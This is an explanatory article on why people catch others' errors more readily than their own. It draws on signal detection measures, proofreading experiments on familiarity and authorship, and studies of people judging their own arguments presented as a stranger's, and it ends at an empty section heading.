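# Why people catch others' mistakes more readily than their own

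## What is being compared, and how it can be measured

People often overlook errors in their own writing, arguments and computer code that a second person finds quickly. The self-other asymmetry is the difference in how well someone detects errors in their own work and in another's. Its most familiar setting is proofreading. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) ran experiments to test the common intuition that one's own writing is harder to proofread. That intuition could be right for several reasons, and it could also come partly from which errors people remember.

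An author reads a two-page memo five times before sending it and never notices that "form" should be "from". A colleague opens the memo and sees the typo at once.

Suppose the author had a 70% chance of catching the typo on each reading, independent of the earlier readings. The probability of missing it five times would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. So either the author was very unlucky, or whatever made the author miss the typo the first time kept having the same effect. Mathematical models of proofreading have often assumed that the chance of detection stays constant from one reading to the next. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* describes that assumption as probably reasonable for documents of fifty pages or more, but a memo is much shorter.

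The case does not show that the colleague is the better checker. Nobody counted the typos the author had already fixed, or looked for others the colleague missed. People also retell such stories because of how they ended, so the 1-in-400 cases get disproportionate attention.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Comparing two checkers requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags. The false alarm rate is necessary because a checker can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

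Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first used to study the senses, puts the two together. Each item gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Items with errors give more of it on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The checker flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold. This threshold is the criterion: how much evidence of an error the checker demands. Sensitivity, written d', is how well the checker tells errors from correct items. For a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F,

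d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The usual measure of the criterion, which appears for example in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. A higher c means a stricter criterion.

Now suppose someone checks 200 sentences by a colleague, of which 100 contain an error, and then 200 sentences of their own with the same make-up. On their own sentences the hit rate drops from 70% to 50%. At least two different changes could lie behind the drop:

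| Sentences checked | Errors flagged, of 100 | Correct sentences flagged, of 100 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's | 70 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Own, if sensitivity is poorer | 50 | 22 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Own, if the criterion is stricter | 50 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.88 |

A hit rate of 50% could mean that the checker has become worse at telling good sentences from bad (poorer sensitivity), or that the checker tells them apart almost as well as before but needs more evidence before flagging one (a stricter criterion). *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) also argues that when people watch for rare signals over long periods, a falling hit rate alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

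The distinction matters in practice because observers can shift their criterion to suit the payoffs, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. An author who wants to be finished may let doubtful sentences stand, and a reward for each error found might change that. The reward would probably help less if the wrong sentence looks right to the author.

Proofreading is hard to measure in this way because fluent readers rarely flag a correct word. When false alarms start near zero, they can hardly fall any further, and Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a stricter criterion then becomes indistinguishable from poorer sensitivity. A rate of exactly zero also breaks the formula, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Mistaking imagination for reality* uses a common repair, which is to add half a count to the relevant cell. A study that reports only the share of errors caught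 therefore cannot show whether writers see fewer of their own errors or report fewer of them.

### Slips and mistakes

Who can find an error depends partly on the kind of error. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. The person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, as in a typing error. A mistake, in the narrow sense, is an action that went as intended but rested on a wrong belief or plan.

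James Reason gives medical examples of slips and mistakes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting.

Norman argued that to detect a slip, a person must notice a gap between what they intended and what they did. If the intention itself was wrong, the act still matches it, so there is no gap to notice. The physician who rereads the prescription may well notice the stray factor of ten. Rereading will not expose the wrong formula, because the physician meant to use it, so someone who knows the right formula has to catch that error.

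Some slips also go undetected. In one of Norman's examples, a van driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The passenger asked what the driver wanted, the driver repeated the request, and this happened several times without the driver noticing the mistake. Norman attributed this to the driver monitoring at the wrong level, checking that the word came out properly but not that it was the right word.

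The outsider does not always have the advantage. Suppose an author means to write that a drug did not help but leaves out the "not". The sentence is still grammatical and plausible, so a colleague who does not know the result has almost no chance of catching the error, while the author might catch it because they know the result. Either the author or the outsider could therefore catch more errors, depending on the mix of errors in the text.

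### A hundred errors and two equal readers

Everyday impressions of who catches which errors are unreliable even when everyone remembers accurately. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and the author and a colleague each catch 70% of the errors they encounter, independently of each other. The author goes first and removes 70. The colleague then finds 21 of the 30 the author missed.

The author and the colleague are equally good at finding errors, although both will correctly remember those 21 as errors that the author missed and the colleague caught. The colleague could only find errors among the 30 that the author had missed, so the author's hit rate on those 30 is zero by construction. If they had read in the opposite order, the author would have found 21 errors that the colleague missed.

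The author's 70 successes leave little evidence. Norman presumed that people catch some slips so early that no observer sees them, perhaps without being aware of it. The nine errors that neither reader found also leave no evidence. Reason remarks that many errors go unnoticed by both the person who makes them and their companions.

Diaries of errors can show how people catch their own mistakes, but not what share they catch, because people can't record errors that nobody noticed. *Detection of Everyday Errors* used a diary collection of nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes to classify the many ways in which people realise their own errors. Norman also declined to give percentages for his own collection, because observers choose what to record and the records are incomplete.

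A fairer test gives both readers the same uncorrected draft. Each would then find about 70 errors, and about 49 would be on both lists. The overlap can be used to estimate the total number of errors, including those neither reader found. In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya suggested that if one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and k errors are found by both, the total is roughly ab/k. Here that is 70 × 70 / 49, or 100. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, derives a formula for the number that both missed, roughly (a − k)(b − k)/k, which here is 21 × 21 / 49, or 9. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that for independent readers the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, although the result is too loose to guarantee anything about a draft with only 100.

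Real errors are not all equally easy to find, which changes the calculation. Suppose half of the 100 errors are easy, with a 90% chance that each reader catches any one of them, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Each reader still catches 70 on average. But the author now leaves behind 5 easy errors and 25 hard ones, and an equally able colleague will find only about 17 of these, leaving 13. Pólya's formula, applied to the two readers' lists, would give an estimate of between five and six errors left. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a technical note from a volunteer project that prepares digital books, warns of this underestimate.

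A colleague who finds 21 of the 30 errors the author missed might therefore be the better reader, if those errors were mostly hard to find. The number found is not enough to tell which of the two is better.

### What differs between one's own work and another's

If a real asymmetry remains once the counting is fair, it could have several causes, because an author checking their own work can differ from another reader in four ways. The author has seen the words before, knows what they were supposed to convey, believes the work is their own, which may bring pride or indulgence, and checks it with the same knowledge that produced it. These factors usually occur together, but each can occur without the others.

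A typist who copies a stranger's essay becomes familiar with the text without having decided what it should say. This difference between copying and composing seems to matter. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reviews earlier research which found that typing a passage helped people notice misspellings in it later, while composing their own essay from its information did not. Conversely, a manager who tells an assistant what a letter should say knows the intended meaning before seeing the text.

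People can be wrong about who made something. Someone who finds an old unsigned page of their own may judge it as a stranger's work until they recognise it. The relevant variable here is attribution, meaning who the checker is led to believe produced the work, whether or not that person did.

Overlap in knowledge is different again, because it can occur between two people. If both learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher, both will overlook the errors it causes. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, asked Danish high school students to underline the errors they noticed while reading for comprehension, and analysed data from 211 of them. Under most conditions, the more common a type of grammar error is in such students' writing, the less often these readers noticed it. The common errors also tended to sound like the correct form,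 which could also explain why readers missed them. Still, students who answered more questions correctly in a grammar quiz found more errors, as one would expect if checking draws on the same knowledge as writing. A colleague with the author's training may therefore catch the author's slips but few of the mistakes that come from wrong rules they both learned.

### Three research designs

The most natural experiment has people write something and then check both their own text and someone else's. Its chief merit is that the errors are of the kinds and in the proportions that people actually make. But all four differences are present at once, so the experiment can show an asymmetry but can't identify its cause. The texts also differ, because a careful writer leaves fewer errors and perhaps subtler ones. This can be solved by having both members of each pair check both texts, so that author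 and outsider face the same errors. The problem of the hundred errors remains, because the author has already caught the easy errors while writing and the finished text contains only the ones the author missed.

When experimenters plant errors in a text, they know how many there are and can calculate exactly what share readers catch. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave students an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors: four faulty citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that the evidence did not support. A catch counted only if the student's written reason identified the actual fault, and the researchers also counted false positives. Because none of the students had written the report, the experiment measures error detection in general, not the difference between catching others' mistakes and catching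 one's own.

Experimenters can compare how people check their own and others' work by inserting errors into the texts. These planted errors can show how familiarity and knowledge of the intended meaning affect checking. They are of little use for studying mistakes that come from an author's own false beliefs, because the author never believed the planted error and may remember writing something else.

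Results are even harder to interpret when a study mixes natural and planted errors. In the second experiment of *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws* (1997), fifth-graders wrote a story for a classroom anthology and then revised both their own flaws and flaws that the experimenters had planted. They corrected somewhat fewer of their own. This is consistent with a self-other asymmetry, but equally consistent with the planted flaws being more conspicuous or the children not knowing the rules they had broken in their own stories.

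The remaining design keeps the content identical and changes only who people think produced it. If they judge the same item differently when they believe it is someone else's, that belief must be responsible. Some experiments do this by giving people their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. The method depends on a convincing deception, and it loses participants who recognise their own work, who may well be the more attentive ones.

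Stinson, Kagan and Pooresmaeili (2024), in *The contribution of sensory information asymmetry and bias of attribution*, show how much the separation can matter, though they studied judgements of effort, not errors. Their 51 participants pushed a virtual ball up a ramp by pressing two keys in turn, and compared the difficulty of these attempts with that of attempts in recordings presented as their own or a partner's. Every recording actually showed the participant's own earlier performance. To make participants believe that some showed a partner, the experimenter carried files between the two computers on a USB stick in front of them.

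Participants' difficulty ratings did not differ reliably between doing the task themselves and watching the supposed partner. When the researchers separated the effect of performing a task from the effect of believing the performance was one's own, people rated a task about a quarter of a difficulty level harder if they had performed it than if they had only watched it. Believing that the performance was their own had no reliable effect in that analysis. When participants compared recordings directly, they rated those under their own name as slightly easier than those under the partner's, the reverse of what self-flattery would predict. The researchers suggest that participants may have been correcting for a bias they expected in themselves.

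## Reading what one meant to write

People rereading their own memo already know what they meant to write. According to a popular explanation, they miss typos because this knowledge makes them see the intended words instead of the printed ones. People reading a page for the first time also predict words, but less accurately.

### How a predicted word hides an error

Readers' eyes jump along a line of print, pausing briefly, and at each pause only a few letters are sharp. Readers skip many short or predictable words, recognising them from a blurred glimpse and the context. After "the solar", an English reader half expects "system". If the next word is about the right length and starts with an s, the reader takes it for "system" and moves on. A wrong vowel in the middle can go unnoticed because the reader didn't need that letter to recognise the word.

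Eye-tracking research supports parts of this account. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* cites experiments in which readers looked at "popcorn" slightly longer after "adequate" than after "buttered", and were more likely to look directly at words the sentence had not led them to expect.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how expectation and eyesight trade off:

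odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose a memo contains "form" where "from" belongs. From the words before it, a colleague expects "from", with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. A quick glance at the letters favours "form" by 20 to 1, which shifts the colleague's odds to 20 to 9 in favour of "form", so the colleague sees the typo. The author remembers the sentence and expects "from" by 99 to 1. After the same glance, the author's odds still favour "from" by 99 to 20, so the author reads "from" and misses the typo.

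A second, equally informative look would change the author's mind, since the odds would then be 400 to 99 in favour of "form". But the sentence made sense, so the author has no reason to look again. The next rereading starts from much the same expectation, which is one reason five readings can catch few more mistakes than one.

Strong expectations can also help. To notice that a word is wrong, a reader needs some idea of what should be there. An author who looks closely enough to see "form" will easily notice that it differs from what they remember, whereas a colleague with only a vague expectation might accept a wrong word that fits the sentence. Knowing a text well may therefore make people look less carefully but make the errors they do see easier to notice. Much of the disagreement between proofreading experiments is about which of these effects is larger.

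*Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* measured how much prediction hinders proofreading by readers who had not written the text. In its first experiment, students proofread 14 double-spaced pages about the life of Al Gore, which contained 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 missing words. Each misspelling changed one vowel but not the word's pronunciation. The researchers varied the context, so some students saw "systim" after "solar" and others saw it after "cosmos". A context counted as predictable if at least five out of ten people filled the gap with the intended word, and unpredictable if at most one did.

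Students caught "systim" 91% of the time after "cosmos" and 87% of the time after "solar". Across all the misspellings, the 71 students in the analysis caught about 86% in unpredictable words and 80% in predictable ones. Most of the drop came from errors in the unstressed syllables of predictable words, of which they caught only 77%. Two further experiments with different instructions also found that readers missed more errors in predictable words, although the evidence that the effect generalizes was weaker for other words than for other readers. Better readers did not seem less prone to it. Among the 55 students who also took tests of spelling, reading and vocabulary, no score correlated significantly with the size of the effect.

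An author who wrote "system" after "cosmos" should be able to predict that word too. If memory only made every unpredictable word predictable, the author's hit rate for misspellings would fall by about six percentage points. The author's actual disadvantage could be larger, because remembering a sentence may be a much stronger cue than the word "solar", or smaller, because a colleague can predict many of the words too.

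The purpose of reading made a bigger difference than predictability. The three experiments used the same text but gave different instructions, and these were the average hit rates:

| Instructions | Misspellings | Repeated words | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Find errors | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Understand the text | 71% | 31% | 34% |

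In the third experiment, the researchers presented the task as a study of comprehension and added a note asking students to circle any errors they noticed. The figures leave out 14 of the 63 students, who circled nothing. False alarms also fell, from 2.3 per student in the second experiment to 1.7 in the third, so students may have caught fewer errors partly because they were more reluctant to mark anything as wrong. An author who rereads a memo to check the argument is in a similar position. A colleague who has agreed to look for typos is doing a different task, and may find more for that reason alone.

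### When familiarity helps

Early experiments found that people proofread a text better after reading a correct version of it, which would not happen if prediction only did harm. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) had some participants read an error-free version several times before proofreading a version with errors, while others proofread without any preview. Those who knew the passage found about 10% more of the typographical errors, and they were faster. In a second paper with the same title, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible confound from those experiments and again found that readers detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar text.

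The errors in the first study were nonwords, such as "ahout" for "about". Participants might have scanned the page for odd-looking strings instead of reading it, which would be a poor model of an author checking a report. Later experiments therefore used errors that were real words, such as confusing "sail" with "sale" or "mayor" with "major", which participants could find only by paying attention to the meaning of the text. Familiarity helped with those errors too.

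Levy and Begin favoured an explanation based on how readers allocate their attention. A first-time reader has to work out what a passage means while also checking the words, so a reader who already understands it has more attention left for checking. This explanation implies that authors should be excellent proofreaders, since few people understand a text better than its writer.

*Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, however, describes a later experiment in which people became less likely to detect errors as they grew more familiar with the material. The researchers suspected that the test format explained the difference from Levy's result. Levy's participants read and proofread complete essays, whereas theirs read complete essays but then proofread sentences taken out of them. Knowing an essay well may help a reader less when its sentences no longer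 follow one another.

Typing out a passage made later proofreading more accurate, but composing an essay from it did not. Both made people proofread faster, and composing left them with the strongest feeling of familiarity. Perhaps people who had composed a text did have attention to spare, as Levy and Begin's explanation implies, but used it to finish sooner.

### Proofreading one's own essay

None of this shows directly whether authors do worse than other people, but a 1993 study directly tested the common intuition that they do. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life, and 20 minutes later they proofread an essay to which the researchers had added errors, such as "The best part of student like is socializing." One group proofread their own essays, another proofread a stranger's essay after reading a correct version of it three times, and a third proofread a stranger's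 essay they hadn't seen before. All of them knew that the researchers had added errors.

Authors found about 20% fewer errors than students who had previewed a stranger's essay. Those students found about 7% more than students without a preview, which agrees with Levy's results. The gap between authors and students without a preview was therefore smaller, and a colleague who opens a memo for the first time is more like those students.

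Each condition had only about ten people. Among readers of the Al Gore text, hit rates for misspellings had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the essay writers varied as much, the difference between two groups of ten could easily be off by 11 points either way. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the essay writers were at a disadvantage, but it gives a poor estimate of how large such a disadvantage usually is.

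In a second experiment the students waited two weeks before proofreading. This time authors did as well as people who had previewed a stranger's essay. The researchers concluded that the earlier disadvantage came from "overfamiliarity", not from having written the text itself. In their account, authors who have just finished an essay remember it so well that they do not read most of the words closely. They take in an occasional word, which reminds them of what comes next, and fill in the rest from memory. After two weeks they remember less and have to read what is on the page.

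The recovery also counts against pride or indulgence as the main cause. Students still knew after two weeks that the essay was theirs, so if ownership had made them lenient, some of that leniency should have remained. But with groups this small, a modest disadvantage could have persisted undetected.

A more general worry is that the overfamiliarity account can explain too much. On this account, some familiarity improves proofreading and a great deal makes it worse, but where the change occurs is left unspecified. Researchers can therefore attribute authors' poor proofreading to overfamiliarity and their good proofreading to ordinary familiarity. To test the account, researchers need to vary familiarity deliberately and predict the result beforehand.

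Two later studies found that authors have an advantage with their own text. Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012), in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, asked 36 people to write an essay and then search for a particular letter in both their own essay and another participant's. People missed fewer letters in their own essays. This is evidence against the idea that authors barely look at their own words, although searching for a letter differs from proofreading because it doesn't require deciding whether any word is wrong.

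The other study, published in 2009, was about collaborative writing, where authors often have to check text that someone else has altered. A computer program inserted errors into function words, the small grammatical words such as "of" and "the". Each error was another real word, so an ordinary spell-checker would be unlikely to catch it. Participants were better at finding and correcting errors in a passage they had written than in one by somebody else. The researchers thought this was because errors introduced by someone else stand out in a text one knows well. Here, knowing what to expect seems to have helped participants more than it hindered them.

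Researchers tested this again in two eye-tracking experiments published in 2022. In the first, authors found 88.6% of the errors planted in their essays, while people proofreading someone else's essay found 83.3%. If authorship made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100 (p = .059), just above the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The gap was also the reverse of the one from 1993. The experiment included another session one week later and showed no overall disadvantage for authors.

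Authors made fewer fixations, the brief stops during which readers take in print, as one would expect if they relied more on memory. Students who made more fixations and spent longer proofreading generally found more errors, but the authors found at least as many as the others despite making fewer fixations. The simplest interpretation is that authors look less, but knowing the text compensates for it.

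The second experiment tried to create overfamiliarity by having some students study the essay before proofreading it. Among those who studied, authors found 82.8% of the errors and people with someone else's essay found 88.8% (p = .051). This looks like the 1993 effect, but the overfamiliarity account predicts more specifically that studying should harm authors' proofreading more than other people's. The interaction between authorship and studying, which tests that prediction, was not significant.

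The two p-values give approximate ranges for the true difference. In the first experiment, the range runs from almost no difference to an advantage of about 11 percentage points for authors. In the second, among students who had studied, it runs from almost no difference to a disadvantage of about 12 points. The shortfall found in 1993 is at or beyond the edge of even the second range. These experiments are compatible with a small disadvantage when people know their text extremely well, but they give little reason to expect a large one in ordinary proofreading.

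Differences between readers and between types of error were easier to detect. Students missed more wrong words than misspellings, and more errors in function words than in content words such as nouns and verbs. Students with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) found more errors, but reading comprehension and working memory did not predict performance. One group of ten can easily end up with more of the good proofreaders, which is another reason to be careful with groups that small.

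### Errors the author really made

These essay experiments share an important limitation for explaining why people miss their own typos. The researchers corrected the errors the writers had made and inserted new ones, so the experiments tested whether people find errors in their own text, not whether they find errors they made themselves.

Experiments with planted errors may make authors look like better proofreaders than they are. Suppose an author writes "student life" and an experimenter changes it to "student like". The author has never seen the wrong version, so it may stand out, as the 2009 study suggests. If the author had typed "student like" in the first place, nothing on the page would have changed, and the author would already have overlooked the error at least once while writing and might have missed it several more times since.

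They also leave out mistakes that come from an author's own false beliefs, which prediction from memory would not explain in any case.

Classroom research on revision comes closer to the everyday case because students work on errors they made themselves. The fifth-graders in *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws* corrected somewhat fewer of their own errors than of the planted ones, though the planted errors may have been easier. Students who wrote better stories also corrected more errors, especially planted ones. This may be because good writers had fewer easy errors of their own to correct, so their skill showed more clearly on errors someone else had chosen.

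*Assessing the relationship between different types of student feedback* (Diab, 2011) compared students who edited their own essays with students who edited a classmate's. In a random sample of seven essays, the two groups were about equally good at noticing errors. Students who edited their own work revised more errors than those who received feedback from a classmate, but the peer-editing group's drafts improved more overall.

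These results are weak evidence against a self-other asymmetry in noticing real errors, because seven essays are too few to rule out even a fairly large difference. They also show that the final draft can be a misleading measure of detection. A classmate may notice an error that the writer leaves alone, perhaps because the writer disagrees with the comment or does not understand it. A draft can also improve because discussing it with the classmate led the writer to reorganise it, even if neither of them noticed many errors.

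An earlier classroom study found more benefit from peer editing. In *Effects of peer-versus self-editing on students' revision of language errors* (Diab, 2010), two groups of students had lessons from their teacher on editing language errors, but only one group edited classmates' work. Compared with the other group, the peer editors significantly reduced their errors in subject-verb and pronoun agreement, which follow clear rules, when they revised their drafts, but not their wrong word choices or awkward sentences, which are more a matter of judgement.

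One possible reason is that classmates spotted agreement errors that the writers had missed. But the students in the peer-editing group also practised finding such errors in other people's essays, and may have become better at finding them in their own. The benefit could then come from learning, even if people check their own work as well as they check others'. Agreement errors are also easy to explain to a classmate, whereas two students may disagree about whether a sentence is awkward.

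None of these three classroom studies had an author and an outsider check the same uncorrected text. The belief that people are worse at finding their own errors is plausible, but it has much less direct support than its popularity suggests.

### Delay, a new typeface and reading aloud

Common advice to writers is to put a draft aside, change the typeface, read it aloud or read it backwards. All four suggestions make sense if writers miss their mistakes because they predict the words from memory. Waiting weakens the memory, and the other methods are supposed to make the writer pay attention to the actual words.

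The best evidence for waiting comes from the 1993 study, in which the authors' disadvantage was present after 20 minutes but gone after two weeks. The groups were small, and few people can leave a memo for two weeks. The study also doesn't show whether a night's sleep would be enough. The first experiment from 2022 found no disadvantage for authors, so there was none for a delay to remove.

Waiting could even be harmful when the errors are someone else's. The 2009 study suggested that substantial changes to a typescript could make it less familiar to its authors, and so make others' errors less noticeable. It may therefore be sensible to check an editor's changes while the text is still fresh, but to wait before looking for one's own typos. The advice to wait rests mostly on the 1993 result.

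The available test of typefaces used Sans Forgetica, a font that is deliberately hard to read. It was expected to slow readers down so that they would miss fewer errors. Cushing and Bodner, in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, found no benefit. This is evidence against making text hard to read, but it is less informative about switching between ordinary typefaces. Writers do that to make a familiar page look new, and the readers in the experiment were not already familiar with the text.

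Reading aloud has better support. Nebel (2022), in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, describes Cushing and Bodner's second experiment, in which people read passages silently, aloud or in the difficult font. Each passage contained one to five errors in grammar or word choice that a standard spelling and grammar checker is less likely to find. People found far more of these errors when they read aloud.

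Participants did not realise that reading aloud had helped. Both before and after the task, they rated it and silent reading as equally good for proofreading. Nebel, who had been recommending reading aloud to students before there was evidence for it, found this the most striking part of the study. The finding means that personal experience is a poor guide to the other methods. Someone convinced that changing the typeface helps may be no better at judging its effect than these participants were at judging that of reading aloud.

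Reading aloud might work because the reader has to say every word, including the small ones the eyes would normally skip. It also takes longer, which could be the whole explanation. The participants were checking passages they had not written, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to authors. An author who strongly expects "from" may say "from" while looking at "form", and a listener without the text would not hear the mistake.

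Reading backwards, word by word, does the most to prevent prediction because it removes all context. But many errors are visible only in context. Someone who reads "best part of student like" backwards, as "like student of part best", will find nothing wrong with any of the words. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that people find misspellings more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, which require them to combine several words or sentences. Reading backwards should therefore help mainly with misspellings, which are easier to find and which spell-checkers already catch.

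Working somewhere quiet is probably a better use of the effort. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* cites earlier findings that noise makes people worse at detecting errors that depend on context but doesn't affect how well they detect misspellings.

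## Rejecting one's own argument when it seems to be someone else's

An author can read every word of their own memo correctly and still not notice that its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Remembering the wording can't explain that failure. Perhaps authors accept arguments of their own that they would reject from anyone else. Selective laziness is the claim that people scrutinise their own arguments less than other people's arguments that they disagree with.

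The claim is hard to test because one person's arguments may be better than another's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by showing people their own arguments as if a stranger had written them.

### An argument under a stranger's name

Participants first solved five syllogisms, problems that ask what follows from a few statements. Each problem left one premise unstated. For example, a problem might say that a library has novels, none of them in French, and ask what follows about its books. The unstated premise is that novels are books, so the valid answer is that some of the books are not in French. A tempting wrong answer is that none of them are in French. Participants picked one of five answers to each problem and typed an explanation of their choice.

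Participants then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their answer and a different answer with an explanation from "another participant". They could then change their minds. On four of the problems the reminder was accurate, and the researchers had written the explanation themselves. They defended the valid answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

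On the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. Participants who had wrongly answered that none of the library's books were in French were told they had chosen the valid answer. They saw their real answer, with the explanation they had typed a few minutes earlier, attributed to the stranger. Participants who had been right saw the most common wrong answer presented as their own and their correct reasoning presented as the stranger's. In both cases, participants who kept the answer attributed to them were rejecting their own argument.

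Afterwards, participants answered three increasingly direct questions: what they thought of the experiment, whether anything about it seemed strange, and, after reading a description of the swap, whether they had noticed it. In the first experiment, 53% of the 237 participants said they had noticed, as did 46% of the 174 in the second. The researchers excluded those who said they had noticed from the main analysis, along with three people in the first experiment and eight in the second who had switched to a third answer.

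Of the 108 people who remained in the first experiment, 56% rejected their own argument, as did 58% of the 86 in the second. People who had argued for an invalid answer rejected their argument more often than those who had argued for the valid one (66% against 41% in the first experiment, and 69% against 43% in the second).

### Sensitivity and criterion

The second experiment also included a baseline. Before writing any explanation, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then had to justify that answer and could change it. If people judge their own arguments critically, those with a wrong answer should abandon it when they struggle to justify it, while those with the valid answer should keep it.

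On the problem that the researchers would later swap, the share of valid answers fell from 53% to 43% while people were writing their justifications. Of those with an invalid answer, 20% changed it, and so did 24% of those with the valid answer. The counts imply that only two of the eight people who abandoned an invalid answer moved to the valid one.

These figures can be used to calculate the detection measures d' and c. An argument for an invalid answer is treated as an item with an error, so rejecting it is a hit. Rejecting an argument for the valid answer is a false alarm.

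| Task | Rejected, invalid answer | Rejected, valid answer | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, justifying one's own answer | 20% | 24% | −0.14 | 0.77 |
| Experiment 2, judging one's argument as a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| Experiment 1, judging one's argument as a stranger's | 66% | 41% | 0.64 | −0.09 |

A d' of −0.14 is about what guessing would produce. When the same people thought their arguments were a stranger's, they could tell good ones from bad ones to some extent, with a modest d' of 0.67. The criterion also dropped sharply, from 0.77 to −0.16.

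The discussion in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* gives 5% and 13% for the justifying stage instead of 20% and 24%. The 5% appears to count only people who moved from an invalid answer to the valid one. The 13% matches the share of valid answers people changed in a wider count, which was not limited to those who missed the swap. In that count people changed 17% of invalid answers, so d' was about 0.17. Either way, writing a justification did little to expose errors.

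It is uncertain whether sensitivity really improved. The gap between −0.14 and 0.67 is about 0.8, but it comes from 86 people who each made one judgement at each stage. If the two stages are treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the true gap runs from about zero to 1.6. The first experiment produced nearly the same d' when people judged a supposed stranger, which makes it more likely that they can discriminate in that situation. But it had no separate stage for intuitive answers, so the evidence that people cannot discriminate while justifying comes from the second experiment alone.

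The measure also treats every argument for a valid answer as a good one. If someone picks the right answer but defends it badly, the measure counts a reader's sensible rejection of that argument as a false alarm.

### Keeping whatever answer is on record

At the first stage, when people were justifying their answer, they could reject their argument only by changing that answer. At the second, when the argument reappeared as a stranger's, they rejected it by keeping the answer on the screen. Anyone who disliked changing answers would therefore seem lenient at the first stage and strict at the second.

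At the first stage, 67 of the 86 people (78%) kept their answer. If they had been just as reluctant to change the answer that the researchers attributed to them, they would have rejected 78% of their own arguments at the second stage, but they rejected only 58%. The same reluctance would therefore be more than enough to explain their apparent strictness at the second stage, so the rise in rejections from 22% to 58% is not good evidence that people apply a tougher standard to strangers' arguments.

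The same problem affects another result. After judging the supposed stranger's argument, 64% of the group had the valid answer, up from 43%. But the researchers had presented the valid answer to everyone who had been wrong as their own earlier answer. If all 86 people had kept the answer attributed to them without reading anything, 57% would have ended up with the valid one. In the first experiment, the same calculation gives a rise from 41% to 59%, compared with an actual result of 62%.

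Later work by the same researchers shows that people hold on to opinions merely because they believe the opinions are their own. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each of their estimates beside another person's and could revise it. For one country in the first experiment, the researchers showed participants an arbitrary number as their own earlier estimate and attributed their real estimate to the other person. Someone who had guessed 66 years would see 76 as their own guess and 66 as the other person's.

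The researchers measured how far people moved from the number labelled as theirs towards the other one, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.39, so a typical participant in this example would have settled on about 72 years, closer to the number falsely labelled as theirs than to their real guess. In three further experiments, which swapped estimates between two countries, the averages were between 0.22 and 0.29. None of these experiments gave participants arguments to evaluate. The preference for the number labelled as their own was no weaker when the researchers asked for quick answers, which suggests that people did not need time to think of reasons for it.

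Inertia alone does not explain the difference between 69% and 43%, because a general reluctance to change answers would make people keep the attributed answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. Something must also have made the valid answer more attractive.

Participants may have told valid arguments from invalid ones better after the swap without scrutinising the stranger's argument more closely. In the first phase, they had to find the valid answer among five. After the swap, the screen highlighted two answers, one of which was always valid, and people often recognise a right answer more easily than they find it. Familiarity with the problem is a less likely explanation, because participants in the second experiment had already seen each problem twice when they justified their answers, and the second viewing had not helped. A control group could settle the matter by seeing their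 own answer and argument, labelled as theirs, beside the same rival answer. If they did as well as the people who thought the argument was a stranger's, the benefit would come from having a rival answer to compare.

The tasks also had different purposes, since participants first had to justify an answer and later had to choose between two. Students proofreading a text about Al Gore's life found far fewer errors when they were told to read for understanding, and people asked to defend an answer may likewise look for flaws less than people asked to choose. The psychologist Ira Noveck questioned whether justifying an answer in this way counts as reasoning. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, answered that it does, because a reason given to the experimenter could equally serve to persuade another participant. They added that such reasons probably play no part in reaching the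 answer. Their reply leaves open how well participants would have done if asked to look for mistakes in their own arguments.

Neither experiment appears to have a published direct replication. The 2018 study used a similar swap, but with numbers instead of arguments, so it can't show whether the better discrimination would recur.

### Who noticed the swap

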